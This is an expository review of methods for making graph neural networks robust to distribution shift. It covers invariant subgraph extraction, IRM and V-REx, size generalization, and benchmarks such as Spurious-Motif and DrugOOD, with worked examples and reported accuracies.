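# Out-of-distribution robustness of graph neural networks: invariant subgraphs and information bottlenecks

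## How graph neural networks work and how they fail on unfamiliar graphs

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Molecules, social networks and citation records all have this form, and drug design is a prominent application. Like any trained model, a GNN can lose accuracy on graphs that differ from its training graphs. Researchers call accuracy on data from a different distribution than the training data out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization, and it is often poor for GNNs. Two families of methods try to improve it. One predicts only from a part of the graph whose relation to the label should stay constant. The other limits how much information about the graph reaches the predictor. Both address weaknesses in how an ordinary GNN turns a graph into a prediction.

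### From a molecule to a prediction

Ethanol without its hydrogens is two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom in a row, C–C–O. In a graph of this molecule, each atom is a node and each bond is an edge. An adjacency matrix A records the bonds, with a 1 for each pair of bonded atoms and a 0 everywhere else. A second matrix, X, has a row of features for each node, such as its element. Graph classification assigns one label to the whole graph, such as whether the molecule inhibits HIV replication.

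A GNN starts from the node features and updates them in rounds, or layers. In each layer every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours and combines them with its own, a step that researchers call message passing. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, use this form of the layer:

$$h_v^{(t)} = \sigma\Big(W_2^{(t)} h_v^{(t-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} W_1^{(t)} h_u^{(t-1)} + b^{(t)}\Big)$$

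Here $h_v^{(t)}$ is the vector of node v after layer t, and N(v) is the set of its neighbours. Training adjusts the numbers in $W_1$, $W_2$ and b. The function σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

For example, let carbon start as (1, 0) and oxygen as (0, 1), set both weight matrices to the identity, and drop b. After one layer, the outer carbon's vector is (2, 0), the middle carbon's is (2, 1) and the oxygen's is (1, 1). The outer carbon's vector contains nothing from the oxygen yet, because the oxygen is two bonds away. After a second layer it becomes (4, 1), where the 1 comes from the oxygen. A GNN with d layers therefore gives each node information from at most d steps away.

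A readout then merges the node vectors into one vector for the whole graph, usually through a sum, $g = \sum_v h_v^{(T)}$, or a mean. For ethanol after one layer, the sum is (5, 2). Sums and means ignore order, so renumbering the atoms does not change the graph vector. A small ordinary network, the classifier, then predicts a label from this vector.

Every atom contributes to the readout. This architecture does not separate the atoms that cause the property from those that accompany it, so the model can learn the distinction only through training.

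### Risk, environments and information

An environment is a condition of data collection under which graphs and labels follow one distribution, such as one laboratory assay or one molecular scaffold (the core structure that a family of compounds shares). Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a model f in environment e, that is, its average loss there. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all N training graphs and minimizes their average loss ℓ, whichever environment they came from:

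$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(G_i), Y_i\big)$$

The usual OOD objective looks at the worst case instead. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, write it as

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f)$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ includes environments that are absent from the training data. The two objectives can prefer different models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A errs on 5% of graphs in four equally large environments and on 50% in a fifth, while model B errs on 16% everywhere. Model A has the lower average error (14%), so ERM prefers it. Its worst environment is a coin toss.

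Training data cover only some of the possible environments, and a new environment could reverse every regularity in those data. So no algorithm can minimize the risk in the worst environment without assuming something about what can change between environments and what stays the same.

Many of those methods state their assumptions in terms of entropy and mutual information. The entropy of a label Y measures how uncertain it is before anyone looks at the graph:

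$$H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Natural logarithms give nats. Three equally likely labels have an entropy of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once X is known, and mutual information is the difference:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

The mutual information between X and the label Y is zero when they are independent, and it equals H(Y) when X determines Y. It depends on the joint distribution of X and Y, so the same feature can be highly informative in one environment and uninformative in another.

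### What can change between training and test

Under covariate shift, the distribution of graphs, P(G), differs between training and test, but the relationship between graph and label, P(Y|G), stays the same. For example, a company might train a toxicity model on small molecules and then apply it to large ones, where the same chemistry determines toxicity. *Size-Invariant Graph Representations for Graph Classification Extrapolations* (Bevilacqua, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2021) builds on this assumption. The model still has to extrapolate, because the training set may contain no graphs similar to the test graphs.

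The relation between a feature and the label can also change. Suppose chemists in one project built most of their active compounds on the same ring scaffold. The scaffold then predicts activity in that project's data. In another project, most compounds with that scaffold may be inactive, and a model that relied on the scaffold will be wrong more often than if it had ignored it.

One dataset can show both changes. If a functional group determines activity, then P(Y|G) for the entire molecule is the same in both projects, but P(Y|scaffold) is not. Whether the label rule changed therefore depends on which part of the graph one conditions on. This motivates subgraph methods, since a predictor that uses the right part may work well in all environments.

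Distribution shifts can also occur in more ways in graphs than in most other data. Chen and colleagues distinguish changes in structure, such as the density of certain subgraphs, from changes in node attributes, and note that graph size can vary too. In one of their illustrations, the label is whether a graph contains a "house" or a "cycle". Most graphs with a house also contain a hexagon, and most have green nodes, so a model could guess the label from either the hexagon or the color. The shifts can be nested, and each can relate to the label in its own way.

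### The shortcut in Spurious-Motif

Researchers study this failure on a synthetic dataset, Spurious-Motif, because its makers know which part of each graph determines the label. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, built it from 18,000 graphs. Each consists of a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) attached to a larger base graph (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The motif alone sets the label. In the training set the motifs are equally common, and a parameter b controls which base goes with which motif:

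$$P(S) = b \cdot \mathbb{1}(S = C) + \frac{1-b}{2}\cdot \mathbb{1}(S \neq C)$$

S is the number of the base and C is the number of the motif, each from 0 to 2. At b = 0.9, nine in ten graphs with a given motif have the same base, and the other two bases share the remaining tenth. (Wu and colleagues number the bases differently in their main text and appendix, so a house pairs with a ladder under one numbering and with a tree under the other, but this does not affect the results.) At b = 1/3, the correlation vanishes (*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, 2022). In the test set, motifs and bases combine at random.

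Under this formula, the base carries no information about the label at b = 1/3, about 0.21 bits at b = 0.6 and about 1.02 bits at b = 0.9, out of the 1.58 bits needed to determine it. At b = 0.9, a model that used only the base would be right on 90% of the training graphs but only a third of the test graphs, which is chance. The base also makes up most of the graph. Training graphs average 25.4 nodes and a house motif has five, so about four fifths of the node vectors that enter the readout belong to the base. Wu and colleagues argue that a GNN does not need to learn the correct function here, since linking the base to the label is easier and already gives high training accuracy.

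Chen and colleagues trained GNNs on their own version of the dataset. Their ERM model scored 59.49% on the test graphs at bias 0.33, 55.48% at 0.60 and 49.64% at 0.90. To estimate accuracy without a shift, they also ran ERM on data with the training and test graphs shuffled together, and this oracle scored 88.70%. The poor test scores could not be predicted from training accuracy, which exceeded 99% for most of the methods they compared.

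The spurious correlation explains only part of this gap. ERM trails the oracle by 39 points at bias 0.90, but it already trails by 29 at bias 0.33, where the base carries almost no information about the label. The most likely cause of those 29 points is graph size. Wu and colleagues attached larger bases in the test set, so their test graphs average 88.7 nodes, against 25.4 in training, and Chen and colleagues say their version also includes a size shift. Raising the bias from 0.33 to 0.90 widened the gap by about ten points, with standard deviations of 3.5 to 4.8 points between runs.

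Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in their own runs, but with lower accuracy. ERM reached 42.99% with balanced bases and 33.61%, practically chance, at b = 0.9. They used a different backbone (the underlying GNN architecture), so their absolute numbers can't be compared with those of Chen and colleagues. Both groups decided when to stop training using validation graphs free of the spurious correlation. ERM failed even with such a validation set, which real projects seldom have.

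At bias 0.90, a model that uses only the base can reach at most about 90% accuracy, so a network with training accuracy above 99% must be using something else on the graphs where the base points to the wrong label. The scores don't show whether it uses the motif or accidental detail, such as the random node features, which a large network can memorize.

GNNs also struggled in other versions of the test. When Chen and colleagues made the node features correlate with the label as well, ERM's accuracy fell to 41.36% at bias 0.90. In smaller runs without the size shift, GNNs performed well at low bias but became erratic as the bias grew. Adding layers helped somewhat at low bias, but accuracy then dropped more sharply at high bias. An architecture with provably greater power to tell graphs apart did not solve the problem either. A more powerful network can also exploit the base if the base predicts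 the label in training.

Spurious-Motif remains a standard test: *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) still uses it.

### Why larger graphs cause errors

Graph size seems to account for much of the loss, and one mechanism follows from the readout formula. If a graph doubles in size while keeping the same mix of neighbourhoods, a sum readout also doubles, and the classifier receives a vector outside the range of its training inputs. This growth is correct for a task such as counting edges, but unwanted when the label has nothing to do with size.

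A mean readout removes the growth but dilutes the signal. Five house nodes make up about 20% of an average training graph in Spurious-Motif and under 6% of an average test graph. Wu and colleagues used a mean readout on this dataset, and so did Chen and colleagues, which rules out a growing sum as the cause of their losses and leaves dilution as a candidate. (This is an inference from the formula and the node counts, and neither group measured it.)

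Yehudai and colleagues describe a mechanism that involves the node vectors themselves. It is based on the d-pattern, which contains all the information about a node that a d-layer GNN can use. The 0-pattern is the node's own feature. The 1-pattern adds how many neighbours have each feature, the 2-pattern adds how many neighbours have each 1-pattern, and so on. If all nodes start out identical, the 1-pattern is the node's degree, its number of neighbours. Two nodes with the same d-pattern always get the same output from a d-layer GNN. Conversely, for any finite set of d-patterns and any choice of outputs, some GNN with d + 2 layers produces exactly those outputs.

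A graph neural network can fail on larger graphs because training constrains its outputs only for patterns that occur in the training graphs, and larger graphs often contain new ones. In a random graph with n nodes, where each possible edge appears with probability p, the average degree is about np, so doubling n at fixed p roughly doubles the average degree. In preferential-attachment graphs, a common model of social networks in which new nodes tend to link to well-connected ones, the highest degree grows with the number of nodes.

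The resulting theorem assumes that the training and test distributions each contain finitely many graphs, and that every test graph has at least one node whose d-pattern never occurs in training. Then for any graph regression task (predicting a number for the graph) that a GNN of depth d can solve, there is a GNN of depth at most d + 3 that solves it perfectly on the training distribution but makes an arbitrarily large error on every test graph. Counting edges illustrates the construction. A good network computes each node's degree in its first layer and sums the degrees, which gives twice the number of edges. A bad one outputs the degree for every pattern seen in training and an arbitrary number for the rest, so both networks have the same training loss.

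The theorem proves that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Yehudai and colleagues tested this by training a "student" GNN to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" GNN with fixed random weights. The student had the same design as the teacher and more capacity, so it could represent a perfect solution for graphs of every size. They trained it on random graphs of 40 to 50 nodes until its validation loss on small graphs was effectively zero.

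With p held at 0.3, the error rose as the test graphs grew towards 150 nodes. Lowering p to keep the average degree constant made the student generalize far better to the same sizes. Another run fixed the test graphs at 100 nodes and varied p from 0.05 to 0.5. The error was lowest at p = 0.15, where the average degree is about 15, close to the 12 to 15 of the training graphs. So neighbourhoods mattered more here than the node count. Deeper networks generalized worse, as the theory predicts, because longer patterns divide the nodes into more classes and more of those classes are new. The experiment reveals little about the growing readout, because the teacher also used a sum, so the correct output grew with graph size too.

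On real data, the link between patterns and errors is weaker. Yehudai and colleagues trained on the smallest half of the graphs in each of seven datasets, tested on the largest tenth, and measured how much the patterns in the two groups differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Accuracy fell by 9.6 points on NCI1, a set of molecules, where the difference was only 0.16, and by 7.3 points on IMDB-Binary, a social dataset, where it was 0.99, so new neighbourhoods cannot be the only cause of the errors.

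Graph size can also serve as a shortcut, as a base graph can. The class balance of common benchmarks shifts strongly with size. Chen and colleagues report that one class makes up 42% of the smallest half of the graphs in PROTEINS and 90% of the largest tenth, while in NCI1 the corresponding share falls from 62% to 19%. Bevilacqua and colleagues describe how size can become a shortcut even when it has no causal effect on the label. The environment determines a graph's size and influences its features, the label depends on a separate factor, and both the environment and that factor shape the observed graph. A network can then rely on properties produced by the environment that happen to correlate with the label in the training set.

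Bevilacqua and colleagues address this by describing a graph through quantities that do not change with its size. In a random graph where each pair of nodes is connected with probability 0.3, the expected number of edges grows from about 368 at 50 nodes to about 3,350 at 150, but the expected density of edges stays at 0.3. They generalize this from edges to all small connected subgraphs, dividing the count of each by the number of ways it could have been placed. The result is approximately the same across sizes under their model of how graphs arise. That model is a strong assumption about the data, and the method protects only against the shifts that the model covers.

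### Why IRM and V-REx did not help

Machine-learning researchers had general remedies for unstable correlations before they turned to graphs. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. Chen and colleagues apply it to a GNN with an encoder h, which maps the graph to a vector, and a classifier ρ. With m training environments, and with $R^e(\rho, h)$ for the risk of the combined model in environment e, their definition amounts to:

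$$\min_{h, \rho} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(\rho, h) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(\rho, h) = \min_{\rho'} R^e(\rho', h) \;\; \text{for } e = 1, \dots, m$$

Suppose Spurious-Motif has two training environments, with b = 0.9 and b = 0.6. If the encoder passes on only the base, the best classifier under the usual cross-entropy loss assigns the matching label a probability of 0.9 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. No single classifier is optimal in both, so this encoder violates the constraint. If the encoder passes on the motif instead, the same confident classifier is optimal in both. The constraint is hard to impose exactly, so the practical version, IRMv1, penalizes the gradient of each environment's risk with respect to the classifier, because that gradient is zero at an optimum.

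Krueger and colleagues introduced V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, in 2021. It penalizes differences in risk between environments directly:

$$\min_f \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big)$$

The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes differences in error between environments. In the two imagined environments, a rule that uses only the base is wrong on 10% of the graphs in one and 40% in the other, which gives a variance of 0.0225. A rule that uses the motif makes no errors in either, so its penalty is zero.

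Chen and colleagues ran both methods in the same test as ERM. The table gives their test accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets. In the "Mixed" version, the node features also correlate with the label.

| Shift and bias | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, 0.33 | 59.49 (3.50) | 57.15 (3.98) | 54.64 (3.05) |
| Structure, 0.60 | 55.48 (4.84) | 61.74 (1.32) | 53.60 (3.74) |
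| Structure, 0.90 | 49.64 (4.63) | 45.68 (4.88) | 48.86 (9.69) |
| Mixed, 0.33 | 58.18 (4.30) | 58.20 (1.97) | 57.82 (5.93) |
| Mixed, 0.60 | 49.29 (8.17) | 49.29 (3.67) | 48.25 (2.79) |
| Mixed, 0.90 | 41.36 (3.29) | 40.73 (1.93) | 43.27 (1.32) |

Neither IRM nor V-REx reliably beat ERM. At the strongest structural bias, IRM scored 45.68% and V-REx 48.86%, both below ERM, though the results vary too much between runs to call either method worse. IRM beat ERM by six points at bias 0.60 but fell behind at 0.33 and 0.90, so the gain looks more like chance or a side effect of the penalty than successful removal of the shortcut.

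The most direct explanation is that the methods had no real environments to compare. Graph datasets usually lack environment labels, because assigning them takes expert knowledge, so Chen and colleagues divided the training graphs at random. Random parts of one dataset all contain the same correlation. If 9,000 training graphs with b = 0.9 are split into two random halves, the rule that uses only the base errs on about 10% of each, give or take half a point, so the variance penalty is practically zero. The same classifier is optimal in both halves, so it already satisfies the IRM constraint. Chen and colleagues compare random partitioning to mini-batching, the routine practice of training a network on small portions of the data at a time. Wu and colleagues also used random groups, and at b = 0.9 they measured 35.12% for IRM and 34.81% for V-REx against 33.61% for ERM, differences within the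 spread of the runs.

The difficulty in this dataset goes beyond missing environment labels. All the training graphs share a single value of b, so there is only one environment and no true partition for labels to record. Splitting the graphs by whether the base matches the motif would make the shortcut's failure visible, but making that split requires either already knowing the shortcut or having a method to infer it.

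Proper labels might not have been enough either. A network that fits over 99% of its training graphs has near-zero risk in every environment, real or random, so both penalties are near zero too, however it fits them. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this on MNIST-75sp, a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, where IRM had higher training accuracy than their proposed method but did worse on the test set. They attributed this to overfitting.

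Comparing environments can expose a feature whose relation to the label varies among them, but it doesn't address the shift in graph size in Spurious-Motif. The test graphs are larger than any in training, so no way of dividing the training graphs into environments will include graphs of that size. Bevilacqua and colleagues object to IRM more generally, arguing that when the representation is a nonlinear function of the input, invariance across the training environments guarantees nothing about other environments. In most of their experiments with shifts in size and node attributes, IRM did not perform well on the test data.

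## What an invariant subgraph is and what it assumes

Subgraph methods assume that each graph contains an invariant subgraph, a part whose relation to the label is the same in all environments, and they train the model to predict from that part alone. IRM and V-REx, by contrast, compare errors between environments and assume nothing about which part of a graph causes the label.

### How the causal model generates a graph

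Chen and colleagues express this assumption as a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes. Two hidden variables lie behind every graph. The environment E can influence S but not C. C generates the invariant subgraph $G_c$, S generates the spurious subgraph $G_s$, and the two together make up the observed graph G:

$$G_c := f^{G_c}(C), \qquad G_s := f^{G_s}(S), \qquad G := f^{G}(G_c, G_s)$$

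In the molecular example, C controls the functional groups (small sets of atoms with a characteristic chemistry), and the environment is the scaffold or the assay.

The label Y always depends on C. The model comes in two versions, which differ in what S depends on. With fully informative invariant features (FIIF), S depends on C:

$$Y := f_{inv}(C), \qquad S := f_{spu}(C, E), \qquad G := f_{gen}(C, S)$$

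With partially informative invariant features (PIIF), S depends on the label:

$$Y := f_{inv}(C), \qquad S := f_{spu}(Y, E), \qquad G := f_{gen}(C, S)$$

Each equation also has a random noise term, which Chen and colleagues leave out for simplicity. The noise matters for PIIF because without it, C would determine Y exactly and S could add no further information about Y.

In the earlier example, a ring scaffold predicts activity in one drug project but not in another. This fits FIIF if a functional group alone decides whether a compound is active, and each project's chemists attach that group to the scaffold they find easiest to work with. Among compounds with the group, the scaffold then adds no information about activity.

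For PIIF, suppose the group makes activity likely but not certain. A laboratory tests a simple version of each compound, then adds a side chain to the ones that worked to make them more soluble. The side chain has no effect on activity, but among compounds with the same group, those with the side chain are more often active. A second laboratory might instead add the side chain to the compounds that failed, hoping to make them active, and the correlation would reverse.

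Spurious-Motif is FIIF because its generator chooses the base according to the motif. To create a PIIF shift, Chen and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels and made the node features correlate with the flipped labels. In those graphs, the motif still matches the original label, while the features tend to match the new one. GNNs lost more accuracy when an FIIF structural shift was combined with a PIIF feature shift than when both shifts were FIIF. Whether a shift is FIIF or PIIF also affects which remedies work, including the information bottleneck.

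### The objective

A subgraph method splits the model into an extractor g, which selects a part of the graph, and a predictor $f_c$, which guesses the label from that part. Chen and colleagues give the two halves a joint objective:

$$\max_{f_c,\, g} \; I(\hat{G}_c; Y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{G}_c \perp E, \quad \hat{G}_c = g(G)$$

The hat marks the extractor's estimate of $G_c$, and ⊥ means statistical independence. In practice, maximizing the mutual information amounts to minimizing the usual prediction loss on the extracted part.

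That term alone would not exclude the spurious subgraph. Under FIIF, the extractor could replace part of $G_c$ with an equally informative piece of $G_s$. Under PIIF, it would score higher by including pieces of $G_s$, because they add information about the label. The constraint has to prevent both. Most graph datasets don't record $E$, so methods can't impose the constraint directly on them, and they differ mainly in what they use instead.

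### Two-piece graphs

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, define a family of datasets that is simple enough to check by hand. The generator first draws a label Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It then creates the two pieces:

$$G_c := f^{G_c}\big(Y \cdot \mathrm{Rad}(\alpha)\big), \qquad G_s := f^{G_s}\big(Y \cdot \mathrm{Rad}(\beta_e)\big)$$

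Rad(α) is −1 with probability α and +1 otherwise, so $G_c$ disagrees with the label with probability α, and $G_s$ disagrees with probability $\beta_e$. For example, a house could stand for +1 and a cycle for −1 in the invariant piece, while a grid stands for +1 and a hexagon for −1 in the spurious piece. The generator then joins the two pieces. The pair (α, $\beta_e$) describes each environment, and only $\beta_e$ varies between environments.

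This is a simple case of PIIF, because $G_s$ depends on the label and not on $G_c$. The generator draws the label before the invariant piece, which reverses the causal order. The probabilities are the same in either order because both labels are equally likely and the errors are symmetric.

The training environments are (0.25, 0.10) and (0.25, 0.20), as in one of the paper's examples. The table adds an invented test environment with $\beta_e$ = 0.80. The table's values follow from the definition by arithmetic.

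| Environment | Accuracy using $G_c$ | Accuracy using $G_s$ | $I(G_c;Y)$, bits | $I(G_s;Y)$, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, (0.25, 0.10) | 75% | 90% | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Training, (0.25, 0.20) | 75% | 80% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Test, (0.25, 0.80) | 75% | 20% | 0.19 | 0.28 |

On the pooled training data, the spurious piece predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and the invariant piece 75%, so ERM relies on the spurious piece. A model that uses both pieces does no better, because the best guess on the training data when they disagree is to follow $G_s$. It is also right 85% of the time in training and 20% in the test. The invariant predictor is ten points less accurate on the training data, and it is more accurate than the spurious piece only in environments where $\beta_e$ exceeds 0.25. The spurious piece is as informative at $\beta_e = 0.80$ as at $\beta_e = 0.20$, because its relation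 to the label has reversed rather than disappeared.

In the same example, the objective, taken literally, selects the spurious piece $G_s$. Since the labels are balanced, grids and hexagons are equally common in every environment, whatever $\beta_e$ is. So $G_s$ on its own is independent of E and satisfies the constraint, and it is more informative than $G_c$ in both training environments.

The probability of the label given $G_s$ does vary. Given a grid, the label is +1 with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. To exclude $G_s$, the constraint has to require that $P(Y|\hat{G}_c)$ be the same in all environments. The 2023 paper uses this condition when it describes invariance.

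Under FIIF, however, that condition is too weak by itself. In Spurious-Motif with several values of b, the entire graph satisfies it, because the base adds no information about the label once the motif is known. Requiring independence from E excludes the entire graph, since the pairing of motifs and bases changes with b. With both conditions imposed, the invariant piece is the best choice in both examples.

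### Premises about the data

The definition requires the cause to lie in a part of the graph that an extractor can separate from the rest. Chen and colleagues use "subgraph" loosely, for any selection of nodes, edges or attributes, but the vectors of the selected nodes can still contain information about the rest of the graph. For example, removing the oxygen from ethanol after the first message-passing layer would leave information about it in the middle carbon's vector. To prevent this, the extractor has to select the subgraph before message passing, or the predictor has to recompute the vectors on the extracted part.

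A second premise is that $P(Y|G_c)$ stays constant. Chen and colleagues derive this from a principle of causal modelling, that the process by which C produces Y doesn't change when other processes do. For molecules this is plausible if Y is a physical property, but less so if Y is a recorded label, because two assays may use different thresholds for calling a compound active. The same functional group would then relate differently to the label in each assay. If α rose from 0.25 to 0.45 in the two-piece example, the invariant predictor's accuracy would fall from 75% to 55%.

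The extractor must also be able to recover $G_c$ from G. To prove their guarantee, Chen and colleagues assume that the steps from C to $G_c$ and from the two pieces to G are invertible, so that each observed graph could have arisen in only one way. Even in Spurious-Motif, where one motif is a cycle, two of the bases (the ladder and the wheel) also contain cycles, so the extractor has to learn which cycle is the motif.

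Even when only one decomposition is possible, the GNN inside the extractor may not be able to find it. Chen and colleagues note that the extractor fails if its encoder cannot tell $G_c$ from $G_c$ plus some of $G_s$, and that the predictor fails if the encoder cannot distinguish the invariant subgraphs of different classes. For example, if all nodes start out identical, a standard GNN gives a hexagon and two separate triangles the same vector, because every node in both has two neighbours. Chen and colleagues recommend more powerful encoders, but in their own runs with one, expressive power was not enough to avoid a shortcut.

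### Three hard cases

The effect of a functional group can depend on the rest of the molecule. The −OH group in phenol, attached to an aromatic ring, is about a million times more acidic than the −OH group in ethanol. Suppose the label counts phenols as acidic and simple alcohols as not acidic. Suppose also that phenols make up 90% of the −OH compounds in one project and 20% in another, and the rest are simple alcohols. The probability that a compound with an −OH group is labeled acidic is then 0.9 in the first project and 0.2 in the second, so −OH alone is not an invariant subgraph.

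Including the ring solves this, because −OH on an aromatic ring has the same effect in both projects. But this larger subgraph is much more common in the first project, so it depends on the environment and violates the constraint in the objective. The causal model rules out such cases by assuming that E has no influence on C, so the causes must be equally common in every environment. Datasets that use the scaffold as the environment are especially likely to break this assumption, because the ring is part of the scaffold.

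A molecule's activity can also depend on several groups. In *Subgraph Aggregation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, for example, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute aspirin's activity to both a carboxyl group and an ester group. The definition allows this, since $G_c$ can consist of disconnected pieces, but it makes training harder. If either of two groups suffices for activity and they usually occur together in the training data, a model that has learned to use one already predicts well, so training does little to make it learn the other. It will then fail on test molecules that contain only the second group.

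Finally, the label may depend on the entire graph. In one case that Chen and colleagues take from the setting of Bevilacqua and colleagues, a function called a graphon sets the probability of an edge between any two nodes and also determines the label. All the edges then belong to $G_c$ and the node attributes to $G_s$, so extraction means ignoring the attributes. If the label is instead whether a molecule's mass exceeds some limit, every atom counts and $G_c$ is the whole graph. An extractor that keeps a fixed share of each graph, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, then discards part of what determines the label.

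### Aggregating several subgraphs

Liu and colleagues address the case of several causal groups with a method called SuGAr, short for subgraph aggregation. It builds on CIGA, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022, which trains the extractor to pick subgraphs that look alike across graphs with the same label. SuGAr trains ten such models in parallel. It randomly removes edges from the input graphs so that the models see different versions, and it penalizes overlap between their choices:

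$$\min \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(R_i + \lambda_1 L_i\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} g_i(G) \cdot g_j(G)$$

Here $R_i$ is the prediction loss of model i, $L_i$ is CIGA's similarity term, and $g_i(G)$ is the list of weights that extractor i assigns to the edges. The product of two such lists is large when both extractors assign high weights to the same edges.

At test time, SuGAr averages the edge weights from all the extractors and keeps the highest-scoring edges. Every predictor then receives this combined subgraph, and SuGAr averages their predicted probabilities. Another variant reduces computation by averaging the models' parameters, so only one model has to run.

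When a graph has only one causal group, the penalty on overlap pushes some of the models towards spurious parts. SuGAr therefore adds models one by one, starting with the best, and keeps each only if it improves accuracy on validation data. This filter works only if the shortcut also fails on the validation graphs. The accompanying theorem assumes that the causal subgraphs all have the same size and that no element belongs to all of them. The two groups in aspirin each have three atoms, not counting hydrogen, so they meet the size condition, but a three-atom nitro group and a one-atom hydroxyl group would not.

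Liu and colleagues tested SuGAr on Spurious-Motif and on SUMotif, a variant in which two motifs together determine the label. They also used DrugOOD, a collection of drug-activity datasets split by assay, scaffold or size. DrugOOD scores are ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random active compound above a random inactive one, and random guessing gives 50%. The DrugOOD row is this report's unweighted average of their six results.

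| Dataset | ERM | CIGA | Plain ensemble of CIGA models | SuGAr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious-Motif, bias 0.90 | 36.89 | 53.20 | 61.25 | 84.80 |
| SUMotif, bias 0.90 | 40.34 | 48.28 | 54.84 | 77.71 |
| DrugOOD, mean of six | 70.14 | 71.00 | 73.40 | 74.46 |

On the synthetic data, SuGAr far outperforms even an ordinary ensemble of ten CIGA models. But its lead over CIGA is about as large with one causal motif (32 points) as with two (29 points). Averaged over all three bias levels, the lead is 24 points with one motif and 29 with two. Most of the benefit therefore cannot come from finding additional causal groups. Combining several extractors may instead correct the mistakes of individual ones. On DrugOOD, SuGAr beats ERM by 4.3 points on average, and the ordinary ensemble beats it by 3.3.

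### Generating the invariant part

In *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) question whether the causal part of a graph can be extracted. They argue that a single atom can carry both invariant and spurious information because it interacts with other atoms. An extractor must then either keep the atom and include spurious information or drop it and lose invariant information.

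Their method, GRM, builds a new graph instead. A GNN assigns each node i a random vector $z_i$, with a mean and a spread that depend on the input graph. A linear map turns this vector into new node features, and another map f gives the weight of the edge between nodes i and j:

$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(f(z_i)^\top f(z_j)\big)$$

The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. GRM does not round these values to "edge" or "no edge". The generated graph has the same nodes as the original, so an atom can contribute partially. This could suit the phenol example, where the meaning of −OH depends on its surroundings. However, the result is no longer a piece of the molecule that a chemist could point to.

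Training combines three losses. The first is the ordinary prediction loss, and the second keeps the node vectors and edge weights close to simple fixed distributions. The third is meant to reduce the environment's influence by pulling each node's vector towards a vector computed from influential nodes elsewhere in the same environment. In graph classification those other nodes would belong to other graphs, so GRM uses nodes from the input graph instead. The third loss then does not directly use the other graphs in the environment, which weakens the argument that it removes environment-specific information.

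The evidence comes mostly from node classification, which means labeling individual nodes in a large network. GRM had the best average score on all six node classification datasets. On Elliptic, a network of Bitcoin transactions that changes over time, it reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 88.0, against 71.8 for the next best method. The differences were much smaller in graph classification, where GRM beat the strongest earlier method (Chen and colleagues, 2023) by 0.07 to 0.51 points on four datasets. These results are weak evidence that generating the subgraph is better than extracting it, because Wang and colleagues report neither the spread between runs nor an ERM baseline for them.

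### Necessity and sufficiency

Another reply, from Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) in *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution*, is that an invariant feature can include too much or too little of the graph. (This is a different team from the one behind CIGA.) In their example, a model has to distinguish graphs labelled "house" from graphs labelled "grid". A detail found in some houses but no grids is sufficient for the label "house" but not necessary, while a square is necessary but not sufficient, because every house has one and so do some grids.

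They score a candidate by its probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), a concept from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It is the probability that the label would be y if the feature were present and would not be y if it were absent. Data alone cannot show both outcomes for the same graph, so the method, SNIGL, maximizes a lower bound:

$$\mathrm{PNS}(c, y) \;\geq\; \max\left(\frac{P(Y=y\,|\,C=c) - P(Y=y)}{1 - P(C=c)},\; 0\right)$$

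The fraction simplifies to $P(y|c) - P(y|\text{not } c)$, the label's frequency among graphs with the feature minus its frequency among graphs without it. Suppose half of all graphs are houses and half are grids. A detail found in 40% of houses and no grids has a bound of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. A square found in all houses and 60% of grids also has a bound of 0.625. The complete house shape, found in all houses and no grids, has a bound of 1.

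The bound assumes that the feature is a cause of the label and that the two have no common cause. It does not distinguish invariant features from spurious ones. In the two-piece example, the invariant piece has a value of 0.5, while the spurious piece has values of 0.8 and 0.6 in the two training environments. SNIGL therefore also uses CIGA's objective to find the invariant part, and the new criterion only refines the choice.

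SNIGL also uses the spurious subgraph $G_s$. When no feature is both necessary and sufficient for a label, $G_s$ can help if the model learns how it relates to the label in the new environment. SNIGL first uses the invariant predictor to assign provisional labels to the unlabelled test graphs. It then trains a second classifier to predict these labels from $G_s$, corrects for the provisional labels' estimated error rate, and combines the two predictions.

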